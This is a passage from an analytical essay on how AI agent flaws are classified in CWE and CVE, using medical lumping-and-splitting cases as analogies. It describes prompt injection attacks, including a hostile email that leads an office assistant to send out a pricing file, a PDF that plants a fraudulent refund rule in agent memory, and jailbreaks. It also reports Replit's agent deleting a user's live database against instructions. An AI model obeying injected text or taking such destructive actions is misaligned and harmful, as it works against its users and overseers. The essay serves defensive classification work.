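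VulDB's second label, CWE-349, captures the mixing of trusted and untrusted material, which CWE-1427 describes only in part. However, VulDB lists the two labels side by side without explaining whether one mistake led to the other or whether it was unsure which label to choose. It gives the command execution no label. The record for Lavish, an editor used with AI agents, has four labels, the last of which is CWE-1427. These cover several distinct mistakes, because a local server that didn't authenticate requests let a malicious website both read files and send text to the agent. Anyone who counts records by label needs to know whether a record's labels describe separate mistakes, a chain of mistakes, or alternative classifications of the same mistake.

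### How reliable are the labels?

At least one record under CWE-1427 very probably has nothing to do with language models. CVE-2026-106020 affects the installer for a tool from Johnson Controls, which makes building-control products. Its description lists the cause as improper neutralisation of input for LLM prompting, but the result as search order hijacking, where a program looks for a file in several places and loads the attacker's copy because it finds that one first. The record also lists CAPEC-471, the attack pattern for search order hijacking, and mentions no model, chatbot or prompt except in the name of the CWE entry.

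CWE-1427 is probably a typo, with an extra digit, for CWE-427, Uncontrolled Search Path Element, which covers this kind of mistake. NVD's *CVE-2026-21661* shows that Johnson Controls used CWE-427 for a similar flaw in another product, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21661* (2026) dates that record to May 2026. Only Johnson Controls could confirm the error. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added an assessment of the flaw's impact on 10 November, four days after publication, but the mid-November list still used CWE-1427.

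One wrong record is more than three per cent of a group of 29, though it would hardly matter for a weakness with thousands of cases. This one has a severity score of 8.6, so it would also raise the group's average severity.

Finding less obvious errors requires a second opinion. NVD's staff compare some CNAs' labels with their own. In NVD's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026), NVD and VulnCheck agreed on 59.5 per cent of labels, apparently 25 of 42. That is a small sample of VulnCheck's output and may not represent its work on AI. Not every mismatch was a plain mistake. In several cases NVD's stated reason was that more CWE entries applied than VulnCheck had given, and in others that a more specific entry was available. One mismatch, between CWE-1282 (data in writable memory) and CWE-1284 (checking quantities in input), may be another slip of a digit.

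MITRE reports that, among labels that used a Top 25 weakness, the share assigned to entries it discourages fell from about 10 per cent in 2024 to about 5 per cent in 2025. It regards this as a marked improvement in root cause mapping. However, the figure measures whether CNAs choose a suitable kind of entry, not whether the entry is correct, so the Johnson Controls record would pass. MITRE notes that comparing mapping practices between CNAs could be informative, but it had not done so.

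At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research on how well language models classify flaws. The models were better at deciding whether code was vulnerable than at choosing the exact CWE entry, and they sometimes chose the wrong entry from the right family. Okeke concluded that they could help narrow the options but should not be treated as authoritative. The test used labels inherited from NVD, which Okeke acknowledged may contain errors, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may have been correct answers.

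This matters more as the number of reports grows. Some forum participants described a tenfold increase, and many said AI was already helping them draft CVE records. A model that reliably found the right CWE family would have placed the OpenClaw folder flaw near CWE-77 and CWE-1427. The person reviewing its answer would still have had to choose between the two, and CNAs already disagree about that choice.

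## Is an agent's openness to manipulation a weakness at all?

CNAs will struggle to label manipulated agents consistently while specialists disagree about where the mistake lies. Some treat a model that follows a stranger's instructions as another unreliable component and look for the mistake in the software that relied on it. Others think the old terms misdescribe the problem and encourage developers to expect a fix that doesn't exist.

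### The case for treating AI as software

Jonathan Spring, a technical adviser at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has argued for years that existing concepts are enough. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a CISA essay from August 2023, Lai and Spring describe AI as a type of software system and conclude that its makers should follow the same security practices as other software makers, including the use of CVE identifiers. They also point out that an attacker can change a model's output by breaking into the server through a known flaw instead of fooling the model, so protecting the model matters mainly once the rest of the system is secure.

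A shared vocabulary also has practical benefits. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) used thought experiments to explore what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. They expected the identifiers to help researchers communicate with the people who deploy and manage these systems, and to introduce the researchers to operational security. A separate vocabulary for agents might lose some of these benefits.

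MITRE's view that CWE describes insecure behaviour, whatever produces it, supports the same conclusion. Its AI view cites the CISA essay and a 2026 conference talk by Spring, "AI Systems Are Software Systems". MITRE has also applied the principle to CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection. The copy of that entry in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists training as one of the stages at which the weakness can arise, if the developer does not allow for malicious inputs. A developer can therefore introduce a CWE weakness without writing any faulty code.

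NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* goes further and places the flaw almost entirely outside the model. It compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time. The database answers each query as designed, and the flaw is in the application that let the attacker query it. Before assigning a CVE identifier to a model, NVIDIA would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether an identifier for that model would help users fix the problem. It thinks both answers are nearly always no. Its one possible exception is a model deliberately poisoned during training, because that is a distinct model that users can identify and replace.

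On this view, the office assistant's maker gave it too much access and failed to check what it sent. The maker can fix both now by limiting the folders the assistant searches and asking the employee before a file leaves the company. The best argument for the "AI is software" position is that nobody has to wait for a model that can't be fooled.

NVIDIA's questions are less useful for deciding what belongs in CWE. If every model is open to the same attack, a separate CVE record for each would add little, but CWE exists to list mistakes that recur across products. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a comparison of systems for reporting AI flaws, notes that universal vulnerabilities often affect several models or providers. That makes coordinating their disclosure harder but is no reason to leave the underlying weakness out of a shared list. In addition, the office assistant's model probably did not work as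 intended, since its developers had trained it to disregard instructions from strangers.

### The case that no patch removes the problem

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the opposing argument in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warns that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. David C had noticed that many security professionals with web application experience assumed the two were conceptually similar.

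A database engine executes instructions but only stores data or uses it in a query. Parameterised queries rely on that difference. A language model predicts the next token (a small piece of text) from the tokens so far. It has no separate channel for the employee's request and no built-in rule that an email is only material to read.

Developers can train a model to give some instructions priority, mark outside text as data, or add a detector for hostile prompts. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but sees them as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable, as SQL injection is.

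An agent that resists most manipulation is still vulnerable to repeated attempts. Suppose the office assistant ignores 99 out of 100 hostile emails, and each attempt is independent. If an attacker sends 100 emails, the chance that the assistant obeys at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. If better training raises its resistance to 999 out of 1,000, the chance is still about 10 per cent. A real attacker would also learn from the failures and reword the message. A developer who tested the assistant with one hostile email would probably see nothing wrong.

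None of the three objections to calling an agent's openness to manipulation a weakness disqualifies a flaw from CWE or CVE. The objections are that no line of code is at fault, the failure happens only some of the time, and no patch removes it. CWE lists race conditions, which cause failures only when two operations overlap. The CVE Program's 2024 rules told CNAs to assign identifiers whether or not a fix was available. They also allowed a CNA to recognise a new vulnerability when faster computers made an old encryption algorithm insecure, even though the code had not changed.

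The harder problem is deciding what fix a CWE entry would recommend. Programmers can prevent a race condition by making one operation wait for the other, and they can replace an old algorithm. But nobody yet knows how to build a model that can read a stranger's email and is certain never to follow instructions in it. "The model can be manipulated" would therefore make a poor base-level entry.

David C's definition of prompt injection suggests that the weakness is a design mistake. Developers combine their instructions with untrusted content, then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary had separated the two, when no such boundary exists. An online shop makes a similar mistake if it accepts whatever price the customer's browser sends. Developers can avoid the mistake by assuming that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person and limiting what happens when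 it does.

An agent's openness to manipulation is better understood as a known property of one of its components, and the weakness as a design that relies on the component not having that property. Spring and David C would probably disagree about how new this is, but they would recommend much the same fixes. Lai and Spring concede that some AI-specific problems remain after ordinary security work. They say that inputs that force a model to misclassify something are "practically different" from ordinary input validation failures, even if conceptually similar.

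### Does CWE-1427 belong under command injection?

CWE-77, the parent of CWE-1427, covers failures to neutralise "special elements" in outside input. Some attacks on models fit this description well. Many models use reserved markers to show where the developer's instructions end and the user's message begins. If an application lets outsiders include those markers in their text, they can make that text look like the developer's. MITRE advises keeping such syntax out of prompts, which a filter can do. The OpenClaw folder name was a similar case.

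The email about the pricing file had no special elements to remove. A filter could look for known hostile phrases instead, but David C advises against relying on this, because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways.

MITRE could reply that the resulting behaviour is the same, because in both cases outside text changes what a later component does. That is a fair reason to group them for some purposes, such as teaching developers to distrust outside text. But a parent entry also affects how well people expect a remedy to work. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare in websites because developers adopted better defaults and methods. A security team that thinks of prompt injection as another command injection may expect a similar decline, and may buy a filter when it should remove a permission instead.

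CWE-77 therefore works well as a parent for failures to remove reserved syntax, but not for manipulation in plain language. The mapping note on CWE-1427 already suggests that indirect prompt injection may have another root cause. CWE-349, which covers mixing untrusted with trusted data, comes closer to describing that cause because its definition does not depend on being able to identify and neutralise the dangerous part of a message.

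### The agent as a confused deputy

David C suggests viewing prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The idea of a confused deputy comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 account of an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and name a file where it should save debugging information. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write to files there. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging information. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing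 records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part of the compiler that wrote debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Rejecting the name of the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and rejecting the whole directory would have blocked people entitled to write there. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and its own permission. It had no way to specify which one to use.

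Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which both identify a file and grant permission to use it, so nobody can identify a file this way without also having permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their output file instead of a name, and those with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

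Much of this fits the office assistant. It had authority that the outsider lacked and used it for the outsider's benefit. The file store checked the assistant's credentials but could not detect that a stranger had prompted the search. The danger also came from the assistant's combination of permissions. If it had been able to read files but not send mail, it could not have sent the pricing file out.

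These differences affect the repair, however. The compiler could not separate its two authorities, whereas the assistant had only the employee's authority and misjudged whose wishes to carry out. Asking the assistant to declare whose authority it was using would not help much, because a model that mistook the outsider's paragraph for part of its task would probably name the employee.

Capabilities have a related problem. When the employee asks the assistant to answer routine mail, it isn't yet clear which files the replies will need. If the employee hands over capabilities for every file, the model can still select the pricing file. Capabilities help only if software outside the model controls which ones are available at each step. David C recommends a rule like this, taken from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone,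 its privileges should drop to that person's. The assistant would then lose access to the employee's files as soon as it opened the outsider's email, and the theft would fail. But it also couldn't send a customer the current price list unless the company had made that list available to outsiders.

CWE has an entry for the confused deputy, CWE-441, Unintended Proxy or Intermediary. It covers a product that forwards a request to another system without sufficiently preserving the request's origin, so that the product appears to be the source. A typical case is a web server that fetches any address a visitor supplies, including addresses on the company's internal network that the visitor couldn't reach directly. The internal system answers because the request comes from a trusted server.

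The entry describes one part of the office example accurately. The file store received a request that seemed to come from the employee's assistant, with no sign of the outsider's role. But the assistant did more than forward a request, because the outsider never sent one that the file store could have processed. The assistant interpreted a paragraph of English, worked out that it called for a file search, chose a file and wrote a reply to go with it.

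Preserving the source would also be harder than in the web server's case, because the assistant's actions depended on the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the outsider's email. A label that recorded the email's influence would appear on the malicious search and on every legitimate search the assistant made to answer the email, so the file store would still need a rule for telling the malicious search from the legitimate ones.

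"Confused deputy" is also a very broad description that covers SQL injection, in which a program uses its legitimate access to a database for someone who lacks that access. The concept is most useful for deciding where to put a defence, because it directs attention to the agent's authority. It is less useful as a root cause, because it does not explain why the deputy was confused. MITRE's April 2026 AI view omits CWE-441 but includes CWE-918, server-side request forgery, the web server flaw described above.

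### When an agent flaw can get a CVE identifier

Whether a case should get a CVE identifier is a separate question from which CWE entry fits it. The theft of the pricing file seems to meet the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, but several of the program's more specific rules make it less clear whether the case qualifies.

Under the CVE Program's current rules, in force since August 2026, CNAs should not normally treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect" detection or exploit mitigation as a vulnerability. A model's trained resistance to strangers' instructions is surely an imperfect defence. If someone gets a chatbot to break its style guidelines and nothing else happens, a CNA has good grounds under this rule to refuse an identifier. The office case is different because the outsider obtained a file, and the rules list an increase in an attacker's access as an example of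 security impact.

The rule makes an exception for techniques that are "fundamentally ineffective". If David C is right that training cannot enforce a boundary between instructions and data, a researcher could argue that the exception covers every model. The wording also allows a CNA to answer that a defence is still effective if it stops most attacks.

Under another rule, CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it leads to surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, but they may exempt defaults that are widely known and consistently well documented. An assistant that sends files to strangers without asking would probably surprise its users today. Its maker could weaken the case for an identifier by documenting the danger clearly, without making the product safer. The rules say that CNAs will have to use judgment and that their decisions may be disputed.

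The CVE Program's own specialists have found these cases difficult. In January 2025, its AI working group reported that a survey of its members on which cases should receive identifiers had "surprisingly mixed" results, according to board minutes (CVE Program, 2025). The minutes also show that the group published guidance on AI-related vulnerabilities on 18 February. *No CVE, No Problem*, an account of the group's early conclusions by the security company Zafran, distinguishes prompt injections that merely get past a model's safeguards from those that lead to a familiar weakness elsewhere in the product, and reports that only the second kind clearly deserves an identifier.

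That distinction works for an injected prompt that makes an agent run code, but it is less helpful for the office assistant, which had no conventional bug downstream of the model. A better test would be whether the attacker gained access to something, or made the agent do something, that the owner's policy did not allow. This would include the theft and exclude the rude chatbot. As of October 2025, the CVE Board was still discussing the need for precise guidance on how to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and it broadly supported publishing case studies.

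Vendors' policies can also decide the matter before anyone applies these tests. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36 per cent offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. The vendors generally accepted reports about data access and authorisation, but often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations. OpenAI generally does not reserve CVE identifiers for flaws on its own servers, or assign them for fixes that only add another layer of defence. If the office assistant ran on its vendor's servers and the vendor had a similar policy, the theft might never produce a CVE record, even if the vendor agreed that the flaw was serious and fixed it.

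### Harm without an attacker

In July 2025 Replit's AI coding agent deleted a live database belonging to a user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to make changes. No outsider had manipulated the agent. Replit responded by separating customers' development databases from their live ones.

The deletion damaged the integrity and availability of Lemkin's data, and the agent violated an explicit instruction. A CNA could stretch the part of the CVE definition about violating a security policy to cover the deletion by treating "make no changes" as such a policy. But that would make almost any serious malfunction a vulnerability and put security teams in charge of errors they have no special ability to prevent.

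The data deletion belongs in an incident record, which can describe what the user asked for, what the agent did and how much data was lost. The agent could reach live data while doing development work and delete it without a person's approval. Those conditions may well belong in a security list instead, because they would amount to a vulnerability if an attacker could have caused the same deletion by planting instructions in a file that the agent read. CWE could classify the missing approval under CWE-356, the entry for failing to consult a person before an unsafe action.

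The same test would exclude many other harms. Suppose the office assistant misreads a spreadsheet and tells the employee that a customer owes £5,000 when they owe £500, and the employee sends a wrong invoice. If the assistant's maker finds no condition that an attacker could use to produce such errors, the case is a reliability problem and needs only an incident record. The proposed CWE entry for behavioural drift would have to pass this test too.

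If the two kinds of record are kept apart, the people who investigate accidents may never tell the people who maintain the weakness list about the flaws they find. Incident records should therefore list any CWE weakness that investigators identify, and a CVE record should link to the accident that revealed the flaw. The loss of Lemkin's database would then be recorded as an accident, and the agent's unrestricted access to live data could be added to the weakness list before an attacker exploited it.

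## When should a new failure be merged with known ones, and when should it be divided off?

The office assistant that emailed the pricing file to an outsider and the chatbot whose user got it to write a poem about parrots both followed text they should have ignored. A CNA could file both under CWE-1427, but it should do so only if the two cases result from the same mistake and don't just look alike. Doctors call it lumping when they treat several presentations as one category, and splitting when they divide one category into several.

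### Many from one, and one from many

In the classic medical discussion, *On Lumpers and Splitters, or the Nosology of Genetic Disease* (1969), the Johns Hopkins geneticist Victor McKusick described two opposite ways doctors misjudge what they see.

In the first, which McKusick called "many from one", a single faulty gene produces several features that seem unrelated. Doctors easily miss the connection when the features belong to different specialties. Eye doctors knew of angioid streaks, which are irregular lines at the back of the eye, and dermatologists knew of a skin disorder called pseudoxanthoma elasticum, but the two were often parts of the same disease.

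In the second, "one from many", different genes produce what looks like the same condition. McKusick's group studied inherited deafness among the Amish and Mennonites of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, where a deaf Amish person had married a deaf Mennonite. Both apparently had a recessive form, in which a child is deaf only after inheriting a faulty copy of the same gene from each parent. If the same gene had caused both parents' deafness, all their children would have been deaf. All three could hear, so the parents very probably had two different conditions that doctors could not tell apart by ordinary examination.

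Statistics are also misleading when a category combines different problems without anyone noticing. Doctors used to count patients with homocystinuria, a metabolic disorder, as cases of Marfan syndrome, which affects connective tissue. McKusick doubted that precise percentages for Marfan symptoms had been of much use before the two were separated. The same doubt applies to averages for CWE-1427, because it covers both agents that could switch off their approval step and agents that never had one.

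McKusick considered differences in symptoms "the most treacherous basis" for dividing a category, because a single disease can vary widely in severity. He considered biochemical evidence, such as defects in two different enzymes, the most conclusive. He also described a physiological test. Blood from a patient with haemophilia A corrects the clotting defect in a patient with haemophilia B, and vice versa, so each must lack something that the other has. Security engineers can run a similar test by repairing the flaw behind one attack and checking whether the other still works.

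### How ClinGen decides

The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a consortium set up by the US National Institutes of Health, assesses the evidence that particular genes cause particular diseases. It first has to decide what counts as one disease. According to *Generating Clinical-Grade Gene–Disease Validity Classifications Through the ClinGen Data Platforms*, about 30 per cent of the genes thought to cause single-gene diseases are associated with two or more conditions. *Lumping versus splitting* (Thaxton, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) sets out four criteria for deciding whether to treat such conditions as one disease.

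The first criterion is whether researchers or disease catalogues have asserted that the gene causes more than one disease. Such an assertion is only a reason to look further. For instance, ClinGen's working group decided that a gene's presence on a laboratory's test panel for a symptom did not justify defining a separate disease, because laboratories deliberately make those panels broad.

The second criterion is molecular mechanism. Some variants stop a gene from working, while others make it overactive or give it a new function. A well-established difference of this kind favours a split. If the mechanism is unclear, the group considers that a strong reason to lump for now.

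ClinGen assesses the third, variation in presentation, by comparing relatives who carry the same variant with unrelated people who carry different ones. If the relatives differ from each other as much as the unrelated people do, the differences probably don't indicate separate diseases.

The last criterion is inheritance, mainly whether it takes one faulty copy of the gene or two to cause illness. A difference in inheritance favours splitting if the resulting conditions have distinguishable features or need different care, but not if two faulty copies merely cause a more severe form of the same illness.

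The group's decision on the ATM gene shows how these criteria combine. People with two faulty copies develop ataxia-telangiectasia, a childhood disease that progressively destroys coordination. People with one faulty copy don't get that disease but have a higher risk of breast cancer. The group split the two conditions because of existing assertions, presentation and inheritance. It did not list molecular mechanism as a reason, so conditions with the same faulty gene can be worth separating even without an established difference in how the gene fails. The group also considered all four criteria for the gene SLC26A4 and merged two conditions linked to it, Pendred syndrome and a form of deafness with an enlarged channel in the inner ear.

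ClinGen lumps conditions together unless there are clear reasons to split them, partly because splitting leaves less evidence for each one. *The ClinGen Syndromic Disorders Gene Curation Expert Panel* also warns of this. Thaxton and colleagues found that when expert panels assessed single features of a syndrome separately, they rated genes such as MEN1 lower than the evidence for the whole syndrome supported. Laboratories might then leave those genes off their test panels, and patients could go undiagnosed.

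CWE's maintainers have a similar reason for caution. If MITRE split CWE-1427 into three entries, the 29 records that CIRCL listed under it would average fewer than ten per entry.

### AIDS: one category before anyone knew the cause

When the US Centers for Disease Control published the first case definition of AIDS in September 1982, a doctor could reasonably have argued from clinical presentation alone that it was two diseases. CDC's *Current Trends Update on Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)* covered 593 reported cases, 243 of them fatal. About half the patients (51 per cent) had a rare pneumonia without Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer, and 30 per cent had the cancer without the pneumonia. Only 7 per cent had both, and 12 per cent had other serious infections. The death rate was 47 per cent for patients with only the pneumonia and 21 per cent for those with only the cancer.

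CDC grouped the cases by a suspected mechanism. It counted any disease that was at least moderately predictive of a defect in cell-mediated immunity, in a patient with no known reason for lowered resistance to it. The cases also had other things in common. Almost 80 per cent were in six metropolitan areas, and about three-quarters of the patients were gay or bisexual men.

CDC acknowledged that its 1982 definition of AIDS would miss people with mild or nonspecific symptoms and might include some with healthy immune systems. Doctors had no reliable, cheap and widely available test, so CDC offered the definition as probably the best available way to monitor new cases. CDC explained in a later revision that researchers had identified the virus only after the 1982 definition appeared. It changed the definition several more times, including a major expansion in 1993.

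Grouping the pneumonia and sarcoma cases early was useful before anyone found the virus, because it let the CDC see that new AIDS cases were roughly doubling every six months. If lung specialists had counted only the pneumonia cases, and cancer specialists had counted only the sarcoma cases, each group would have seen a smaller outbreak and might have looked for a separate cause.

AIDS is a favourable example because a single virus turned out to be responsible, which CDC could not have been sure of in 1982. But CDC's definition rested on a hypothesis that later tests could confirm or refute. A provisional category for agent failures could also rest on a testable hypothesis if its maintainers defined it by a suspected mistake, such as letting a stranger's text direct actions that use the owner's authority. A category defined by the damage, such as "data leaked by an AI agent", would give investigators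 much less to test.

### Autism: a merger because the labels were unreliable

The American Psychiatric Association merged its autism diagnoses for a different reason. DSM-IV, the 1994 edition of its diagnostic manual, listed autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder and "pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified" (PDD-NOS), a residual category for people with autistic features who met the criteria for neither of the first two. The three diagnoses overlapped considerably. Clinicians used the Asperger's diagnosis in particular inconsistently, often calling the condition high-functioning autism, according to *Autism Spectrum Disorder Versus Autism Spectrum Disorders*.

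In 2013 DSM-5 replaced all three with autism spectrum disorder and added specifiers for severity and for intellectual and language impairment. *Subtyping the Autism Spectrum Disorder* says Asperger's was dropped as a separate diagnosis because of confusion over its criteria and the assumption that nobody could reliably distinguish it from high-functioning autism.

Clinicians agreed well on the new diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions without knowing of any previous diagnosis. Their agreement on autism spectrum disorder, pooled across two sites, gave a kappa of 0.69, compared with only 0.28 for major depression in children and adolescents. However, the editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* points out that the trials included no children under six.

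The result also doesn't show that the merger was right. The trials gave no comparable figure for the three old diagnoses, and a broad category tends to produce more agreement because two clinicians who would have disagreed about autism and Asperger's now give the same answer. The field trial report acknowledges that doctors can agree reliably on a sign such as fever without having identified a single disease. Similarly, CNAs would probably agree more often if they filed every agent flaw under CWE-74, Injection, but developers would learn little from the label.

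Some people lost their autism diagnosis when DSM-5 replaced the revised DSM-IV. *Design and Cohort Characteristics of the Social Spectrum Study* applied both sets of criteria to 176 children referred to clinics, and 33 of them (19 per cent) met only the older criteria.

| Diagnosis under DSM-IV | Children | Still diagnosed under DSM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic disorder | 61 | 56 (92%) |
| Asperger's disorder | 5 | 4 (80%) |
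| PDD-NOS | 32 | 5 (16%) |

Most of the children who lost the diagnosis therefore came from the residual category. Five children are too few to show what happened to people with Asperger's, and other studies have conflicting results. *Subtyping the Autism Spectrum Disorder* cites research in which only 50 to 75 per cent of people kept a diagnosis, with the largest losses among those with PDD-NOS or Asperger's. It also cites a study in which 92 per cent of people with Asperger's kept theirs.

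These losses came from a change to the outer boundary of autism, not from merging as such. DSM-5 required both social communication deficits and restricted or repetitive behaviour, and the children who lost the diagnosis showed less of the second. At one field trial site, the share of patients diagnosed with autism fell from 26 to 19 per cent, which the report attributes to patients moving into a new diagnosis, social communication disorder. If MITRE ever merges entries, it should check separately whether the new definition still covers all the old cases.

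A label can be informative even when people apply it inconsistently. *Investigating the borders of autism spectrum disorder*, a review of 81 studies covering 6,644 children with PDD-NOS, found that the diagnosis generally corresponded to a milder form of autism and was clinically relevant despite its low reliability. So CWE entries should not be merged only because labellers choose different ones for the same OpenClaw flaw. Clearer definitions might resolve the disagreement.

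### A test for weaknesses

ClinGen's criteria can be adapted to CWE by asking whether a candidate weakness differs from the closest existing entry in the mistake made, where that mistake enters the product, how it is detected, or how it is fixed. The mistake corresponds roughly to molecular mechanism in ClinGen's criteria. A separate name in another list is only a reason to ask these questions, as an assertion is in ClinGen's process. A difference in the damage should not count by itself.

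The mistake and the remedy should matter most, because developers use CWE to find out what went wrong and how to prevent it. MITRE should divide two weaknesses if the mistakes differ and repairing one would leave the other exploitable. If they differ only in where they are introduced or how they are detected, that is a poor reason for a new entry, since a single CWE entry can list several stages of introduction and several detection methods. If the evidence is unclear, ClinGen's default of merging is sensible.

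A difference in detection is not enough to justify a separate category, as SQL injection shows. A tester who watches only the first request will miss the second-order form, in which the damage comes later. But parameterised queries prevent both forms, and CWE has no separate entry for the second-order one.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and poisoned memory

A broad label can hide differences that matter to the people building defences. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and sorted attacks by the layer of the agent that they target. Three of the attacks share the OWASP label LLM01, Prompt Injection, but Chu argues that they need fundamentally different defences:

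- GCG computes a string of characters that makes a model drop its refusals when someone adds it to a prompt. The defences at this layer include training the model on such inputs.
- PoisonedRAG plants false documents in a collection that a model searches for information. As few as five, among more than 10,000, gave the attacker's chosen answer over 90 per cent of the time. Here the defences include tracking where documents came from.
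- An infectious jailbreak spreads from one agent to others, so the defences include checks on messages between agents.

This is good evidence that "prompt injection" is too broad to be a weakness. It is a weaker objection to OWASP's list, which describes risks and can reasonably group several causes under one risk. Chu's scheme also favours division, because it places two attack surfaces in different layers only if they need different defences and an attack on one cannot be detected at the other without extra monitoring. Different layers therefore need different defences partly because of how Chu drew them. Chu sorted all the papers alone, and nobody measured whether a second person would have sorted them the same way.

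Direct injection, indirect injection and poisoned memory are attacks, so anyone applying the test must first identify the mistakes that allow them. The table gives a plausible mistake for each.

| Attack | Mistake | Where it enters | How to find it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection: the user types the hostile text | Relying on the model to keep its own user within limits | The system prompt and the agent's permissions | Type hostile prompts into the product | Enforce the user's permissions outside the model |
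| Indirect injection: the text arrives in material the agent reads | Letting an outsider's text direct actions that use the user's authority | The link between tools and the model's input | Plant hostile text in emails, web pages and files | Mark the material as untrusted, and restrict what the agent may do after reading it |
| Poisoned memory: the agent saves the text and acts on it in a later session | Saving untrusted text as if it were trustworthy | The step that writes to long-term memory | Trace saved entries from one session to another | Record the source of each entry and check entries before saving them |

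Taxonomies should separate direct and indirect injection, because they differ on all four questions and the repair for one does not stop the other. Suppose the maker of the office assistant limits it to actions the employee is allowed to take. An employee who attacks the assistant then gains nothing, but the outsider still gets the pricing file, because the employee was allowed to read and send it.

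One reasonable objection to this division is that both cases would be covered by the rule David C recommends, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the information. In practice, though, the product can set a user's permissions once at the start of a session, whereas permissions that depend on an outsider's email have to change in the middle of a task. These mechanisms are engineered differently, and a product can easily have one without the other. The shared rule is a good argument for putting both weaknesses under a common parent.

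**Indirect injection and poisoned memory should be divided.** Chu illustrates the delay between poisoning and harm with a hypothetical customer support agent. A customer submits a refund request with a PDF that contains an instruction, in microscopic text, to approve that customer's future refunds above $500 without verification. The agent saves the instruction to memory and otherwise handles the request normally. Six weeks later, it retrieves the instruction while handling another request and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund, yet neither session's log looks suspicious on its own.

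If the agent's maker had restricted its permissions only while it was reading the PDF, the restriction would have ended long before the second request. A-MemGuard, a defence that Chu reviews, saves a memory entry only if several sources agree. It stopped more than 95 per cent of attacks while reducing throughput by about 15 per cent, but it would not have prevented the theft of the pricing file, which involved no saved memory. In second-order SQL injection, by contrast, one repair prevents both the immediate and the delayed attack.

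**Poisoned memory should be divided from direct injection.** Chu cites MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries, with no hostile document, and succeeds in planting entries in memory 98.2 per cent of the time. Because the text can arrive by direct or indirect injection, poisoned memory is not just a delayed kind of indirect injection. If several users share the agent's memory, one user's entry can affect what the agent does for another. Limiting the first user's permissions does not help, because the agent later acts with the second user's.

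The same test also supports merging some failures. Hostile emails, web pages and calendar invitations look different and may need different test cases, but if the agent treats all of them as trustworthy, the mistake and the remedy are the same. Chu reaches a similar conclusion about attacks through tools, and traces every documented one to products that feed tool output to the model without marking how far to trust it. That is a strong claim for one person's reading of the literature, but it is a good reason not to create an entry for each kind of document.

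Old records can stay useful after a category is divided. When ClinGen splits a disease, the disease catalogue Mondo adds new terms under the existing one, according to Mondo's *ClinGen lumping splitting*. CWE's hierarchy allows the same arrangement. A CNA that knows only that an agent followed the wrong person's text could then use the general entry, if MITRE allowed it as a label.

### Where the comparison with genetics fails

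Weaknesses have no inheritance, so ClinGen's fourth criterion has no counterpart in the test. The third is also hard to reproduce because it relies on relatives who carry the same variant. The closest software equivalent is probably a group of products built on the same agent framework. If they all contain the same mistake but the resulting damage is very different, the difference presumably comes from the rest of each product. However, developers modify what they reuse, so two products with the same framework may have less in common than two siblings.

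Remedies also change with design. The case for separating poisoned memory from indirect injection depends on how developers build agents today, whereas two faulty copies of the ATM gene cause ataxia-telangiectasia whatever treatments doctors have. If agents routinely stored the source of every memory and restricted their permissions whenever they recalled something from an outsider, the remedy for indirect injection would also work for poisoned memory. MITRE would then have much less reason to keep the two apart, and it would need to repeat the test even if nobody had discovered anything new about the attacks.

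Mistakes in classification can also do more direct harm in psychiatry, where a child who loses an autism diagnosis may lose support at school. Relabelling a CVE record harms nobody directly, so MITRE can reverse a bad division fairly quickly. Scanner makers would still have to update their rules, and anyone comparing counts across years would need to know which records had moved.

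## Where should cases go that fit no category?

Some agent failures will match no entry, however carefully MITRE merges and divides the existing ones. A CNA can leave such a case unlabelled, force it into the nearest entry, or put it in a residual category for cases that fit no other. Medicine uses residual categories constantly, and its main classification has two kinds.

### "Other" and "unspecified"

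The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which countries use to code illnesses and causes of death. Under WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide*, a coder chooses "unspecified" when the patient's record lacks the information needed to select a specific category, as when a doctor writes only "pneumonia". If the record is detailed but no category fits, as when the doctor identifies a rare bacterium that the list omits, the coder finds the closest match and uses the "other" category there.

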